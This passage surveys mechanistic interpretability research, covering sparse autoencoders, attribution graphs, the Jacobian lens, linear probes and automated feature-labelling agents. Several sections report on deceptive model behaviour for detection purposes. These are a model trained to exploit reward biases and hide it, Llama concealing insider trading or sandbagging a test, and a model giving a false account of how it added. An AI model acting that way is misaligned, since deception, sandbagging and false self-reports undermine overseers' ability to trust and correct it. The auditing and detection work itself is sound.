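A theory can lead a researcher to see something that isn't there, as in Olah's example of a dog detector that a linear probe finds one layer too early. It can also lead her to miss things, because she tests only the hypotheses she has thought of. Olah therefore wants accurate descriptions of a network's small parts first, as a foundation for larger claims. In 2023 he was trying to overcome superposition, the packing of many features into overlapping directions, because researchers can't describe the parts until they have separated them.

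Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one on a one-layer transformer and found, among many other features, three for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mainly to the letters and another to the digits. The third made no obvious sense until the team decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. A researcher might well have trained a probe for base64, but would probably not have thought to train a separate one for base64 that encodes readable text.

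Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, extended the approach from features to the connections between them. They drew attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributes directly to another. To estimate these contributions, the team replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a substitute made of learned features and fixed the attention weights at their values on that prompt.

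Two of the results were unexpected. The team had set out to show that the model writes rhyming verse one word at a time and chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line. But after a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". The other unexpected result was that the model added 36 and 59 by using one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit from 6 and 9. When asked how it had got the answer, however, it described carrying the 1. If Llama and Gemma add in a similar way, that could explain why the benchmark search for a carried 1 in those models only partly succeeded.

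Lindsey and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is an interchange intervention, and they could predict its result only because they already had a hypothesis from the graph. But the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs don't explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

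### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens, a more recent tool that reads a list of words from a model's intermediate activations without needing learned features. At its last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a table W to get a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The older logit lens applies W directly to activations from earlier layers. This often gives nonsense in the early part of the model, because those layers represent information in different directions from the last one.

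The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a very small change in the activations h at one layer changes the final activations, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The words at the top of the list are those that h would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across many contexts. Unlike probing, this method doesn't require a researcher to choose a property or label examples.

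One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens gave "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then measured how far the activations pointed along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

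Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with ordinary probes for the unspoken step. They split each probe's direction into two parts, one made up of a few lens directions and the other containing the remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team held the relevant lens directions at their original values. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

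Another experiment separated encoding from use within a single prompt. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed the question. The swap changed its answer from Spanish to French when it was asked to name the language, and from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. Someone who saw the word there during the continuation, without trying the swap, would probably have wrongly assumed that the model was using it to choose the language.

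The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers had no effect. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to report the length or do something else with it. In one such case, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

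The lens can only show concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense. It also doesn't show how the words are related. A researcher who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can guess at an algorithm, but she has to work out the order of the steps herself and then test her guess.

### The lens as a source of leads

Auditors who look for hidden aims in a model often don't know what they are looking for, so a tool that suggests possibilities would help them. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system, such as a bias towards recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the lens's top 25 words, even for prompts like "What is 17 times 23?", but they never were in a comparison model without the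 hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count, while an auditor would have had to notice them among many others.

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The reviewer was persuaded that models store intermediate steps in a form the lens can partly read. The reviewer expected the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, but less useful for confirming them, because it would miss things and give many false alarms.

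The reviewer's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published weights. Swaps between languages worked. But on questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always did better than swapping the intermediate one, so those swaps gave no good evidence that Qwen reasons in two steps. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy. The tests on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

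The same team found, without looking for it, that several Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" ranked highly in Qwen after puns, crossword clues and lines of verse with no context. Qwen's vocabulary includes these phrases as single entries. A probing study would never have started with "what does this mean" as a label. When the team pushed the activations away from these phrases, the model was less likely to recognise that "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" is a pun. Simply removing the phrases' directions had little effect, and the reviewer acknowledges that the phrases may only accompany confusion. Finding out whether they help the model resolve an ambiguity will require a hypothesis about which part of the model uses them and what it does next.

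The lens can also help researchers decide where to put a probe. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied two language models that moved an agent through a maze. They collected a set V of words related to direction and defined the "loudness" of a position in the model's written reasoning as

loudness = log(sum of the lens's probabilities for the words in V)

In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 80% of the time at the loudest positions and 61% of the time at random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The pattern remained after Dimofte and colleagues excluded direction words and the words on either side of them. The lens alone predicted the move correctly only 27% of the time at the same layer. So it could find the places where the model had information about the move, but a probe had to extract it. The lens was no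 better for choosing a layer than the usual practice of picking one in the middle. Dimofte and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the information.

### Probes as detectors

For some purposes a probe needs no explanation. A company that wants to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, or whether its model is lying, mainly needs the right answer without much extra computation. Probes add little because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

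Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple examples, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tried them on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the scenario. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would raise a false alarm, or 10,000 in every million, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this inadequate as a robust defence.

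Developers therefore tend to combine probes with slower checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system in which classifiers that need little compute screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to classifiers that need more. With linear probes added, the system used a fortieth of the compute of the group's earlier single classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how accurate the probes were alone.

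Google DeepMind has put probes that detect misuse into its Gemini products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that existing designs did poorly on inputs much longer than those in the training data. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes in the inputs. Pairing a probe with a language model instructed to act as a classifier gave the best balance of accuracy and compute.

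An explanation might have helped the designers foresee such failures. The study of Gemma found that a probe for truth can depend partly on directions that hardly affect the model's answers, and those directions may not keep tracking the truth on new kinds of text. Without an explanation, a developer has to find the failures by testing, which is practical if she can collect examples of the new conditions.

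*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether interpretable features from sparse autoencoders make better detectors than raw activations. The tests used 113 classification datasets and were made difficult by few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Probes on the sparse-autoencoder features sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and then choosing the most promising method brought no consistent improvement. The features also helped to expose bad labels and misleading correlations, though simpler methods could do much the same.

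These comparisons show that a readable feature isn't necessarily better for measuring a concept. But they only cover concepts for which researchers already have labels, so they aren't evidence against using sparse autoencoders to find something nobody had a label for, like the third base64 feature.

### Practical tasks or full mechanisms

Results like these changed some researchers' priorities. According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was lowering the priority of mechanistic interpretability. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of it and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose problems that bear directly on the safety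 of advanced AI.

Some researchers judge progress by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real problem. For example, a team that wants to uncover hidden aims in models could try to find one that was deliberately trained into a model. These researchers recommend trying the simplest method first, such as a well-chosen prompt, and using something more elaborate only where it does better. They allow for a period of free exploration, followed by a test on a task to check that it has taught them something real. They argue that a plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing, while it is easy to see when a method fails at its task.

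Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information but can easily mislead the programmer. A proper debugger immediately shows her assumptions she didn't know she was making. He also expected real understanding to carry over to future models better than methods that merely work on present ones. He thought progress could be measured, for example by whether researchers find smaller circuits that still faithfully account for a behaviour.

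*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) made a philosophical argument for the same side earlier that year. It compares a network treated as a black box to an oracle, which people can trust only for outside reasons, such as its past record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are faithful to the network's steps as well as its outputs, so that people can judge a prediction by how the network arrived at it. A probe that works for unknown reasons is also an oracle, and its record covers only the conditions in which someone has tested it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that their programme depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise.

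Which approach is better depends on the kind of failure one is worried about. If developers can collect or imitate examples of the failure, a task score is a good guide and an explanation adds little. Knowledge of the mechanism would be worth more, though harder to get, if a future model deceives people in a way that nobody has examples of, because no proxy task will closely resemble that deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six, and the field can fund both.

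### Assumptions hidden in exploration

Vilas and colleagues doubt that exploration is as free of theory as its defenders suggest, since researchers still choose what to examine and interpret what they find. Automating the search doesn't remove these choices, because whoever builds the tool has already decided whether it will examine neurons or directions. The Jacobian lens, for example, doesn't require a label, but it assumes that important concepts correspond to vocabulary entries and that their effects combine roughly linearly.

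Exploratory researchers often begin with small networks and simple tasks because these are easy to interpret, and hope that what they learn will extend to the large systems people worry about. Vilas and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. The attribution graphs and the lens, which came later, partly address the objection because both work on commercial models, though only for some prompts and some concepts.

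Neuroscientists tried to work upwards from detailed brain maps because, like Olah, they feared that inaccurate theories would mislead them. The maps disappointed them, but radical programmes that started from theory had also promised too much, and Vilas and colleagues don't conclude that theory should always come first. Neuroscientists did better when they let theory and biological detail constrain each other. In research on speech, for instance, scientists had long supposed that the brain must divide the stream of sound into segments. That theory suggested studying the rhythms of large groups of nerve cells instead of tracing the wiring of circuits, and when scientists did so, they made progress on how the brain segments speech.

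They sketch the same procedure for how a language model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. The proposed algorithm scores everything associated with France higher, does the same for everything associated with capitals, then adds the two sets of scores and picks the highest total. A feed-forward layer could do the first step by acting as a kind of lookup table. Some of its neurons would respond to "France", and their outputs would favour facts about France. Researchers can check both predictions, using exploratory results to suggest which layers to check, and revise the algorithm or the level if the predictions fail.

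Vilas and colleagues also warn about words such as "encode", "cause" and "represent". Philosophers of science call these filler terms, because writers can use them where they should describe an activity. "This layer encodes the subject's number" sounds like a step in a mechanism, but it doesn't describe what happens to the number.

### Five principles for reaching a mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, try to say what has to happen between an observation and a claim about mechanism. They give five principles and a preliminary one about measurement:

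| Principle | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Ask how far the result depends on the way they measured it. |
| 1. Object of explanation | Treat the choice of neurons, features, circuits or whole populations as a hypothesis, and test it against the levels above and below. |
| 2. Represented or used | Show that the information affects later computation or behaviour. |
| 3. Relevance or role | State the operation a part performs, and derive predictions that rival accounts would not make. |
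| 4. Role or organisation | Find out how the parts depend on one another. |
| 5. What stays the same | Repeat the work across training runs, tasks and sizes of model, then reconsider the choice of object. |

Songbirds show why the third principle matters. When experimenters briefly silenced one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing broke down at once, but the bird soon recovered after they destroyed the region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions, so the immediate symptom was weak evidence of what the region itself did.

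The fourth principle comes from an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, nerve cells on both sides of the brain were active in a pattern that predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its pattern quickly returned. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. It took both experiments to show that each side can maintain the pattern and restore it in the other. Single lesions in a language model miss backup components for a similar reason.

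Sparse autoencoders provide an example of the fifth principle. When trained separately on the same network, they often learn different individual features, although the features together cover much the same space. A researcher who had treated one such feature as part of the mechanism might then need a more abstract description. Hu and colleagues intend their principles as a cycle that researchers can enter at any point, so an exploratory study of one question is legitimate as long as its claims are limited to that question.

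The principles are sensible, and failures in both brains and networks support most of them. They help less with the hardest step, because the third requires a list of rival operations and none of the principles supplies one. Omissions from that list can matter a great deal, since proofs show that several explanations can fit the same network.

### Automating the hypotheses

Language models can now write such lists. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a person types a request, such as features related to Spanish, and one agent searches for features whose activity differs between groups of prompts. Another agent proposes several descriptions of a feature, writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It scores each description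 on seven measures, then revises it to improve on the measures where it did worst.

A standard automatic label described one feature in Gemma-2 as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. For another feature, descriptions as different as computer code and medical research did about equally well, so the system reported that no single label fit. Both results improve on naming a feature after a quick look at the examples that activate it most strongly, because the control prompts can show that a description is wrong.

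The headline comparison is less convincing than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando count how often any revised description ranked above the original one:

| Model that wrote the descriptions | A revised description ranked first | Features tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 83.3% | 60 |

The system wrote up to four revisions of each original description. If the original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time, or 67% with only two revisions. The table therefore doesn't show that a typical revision is better than the original, and with GPT-4o mini the original may have been better than a typical revision. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on prompts that weren't used to choose either.

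A system of this kind narrows the gap between exploratory and hypothesis-led work. It finds a feature without being told where to look, and minutes later it can test rival ideas about that feature. It also records the descriptions that failed, which people seldom publish. But its hypotheses are only about which inputs activate a feature. Intervening on the feature is optional and doesn't normally affect the ranking, so a description can rank first even if the model never uses the feature. The agents can also propose only descriptions that a language model would think of, and the right description may be an odd one, as it was for the third base64 feature. To propose an explanatory model, an agent would have to state what the network does with a feature and predict the new answer after a swap, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they exchanged the spider for an ant.
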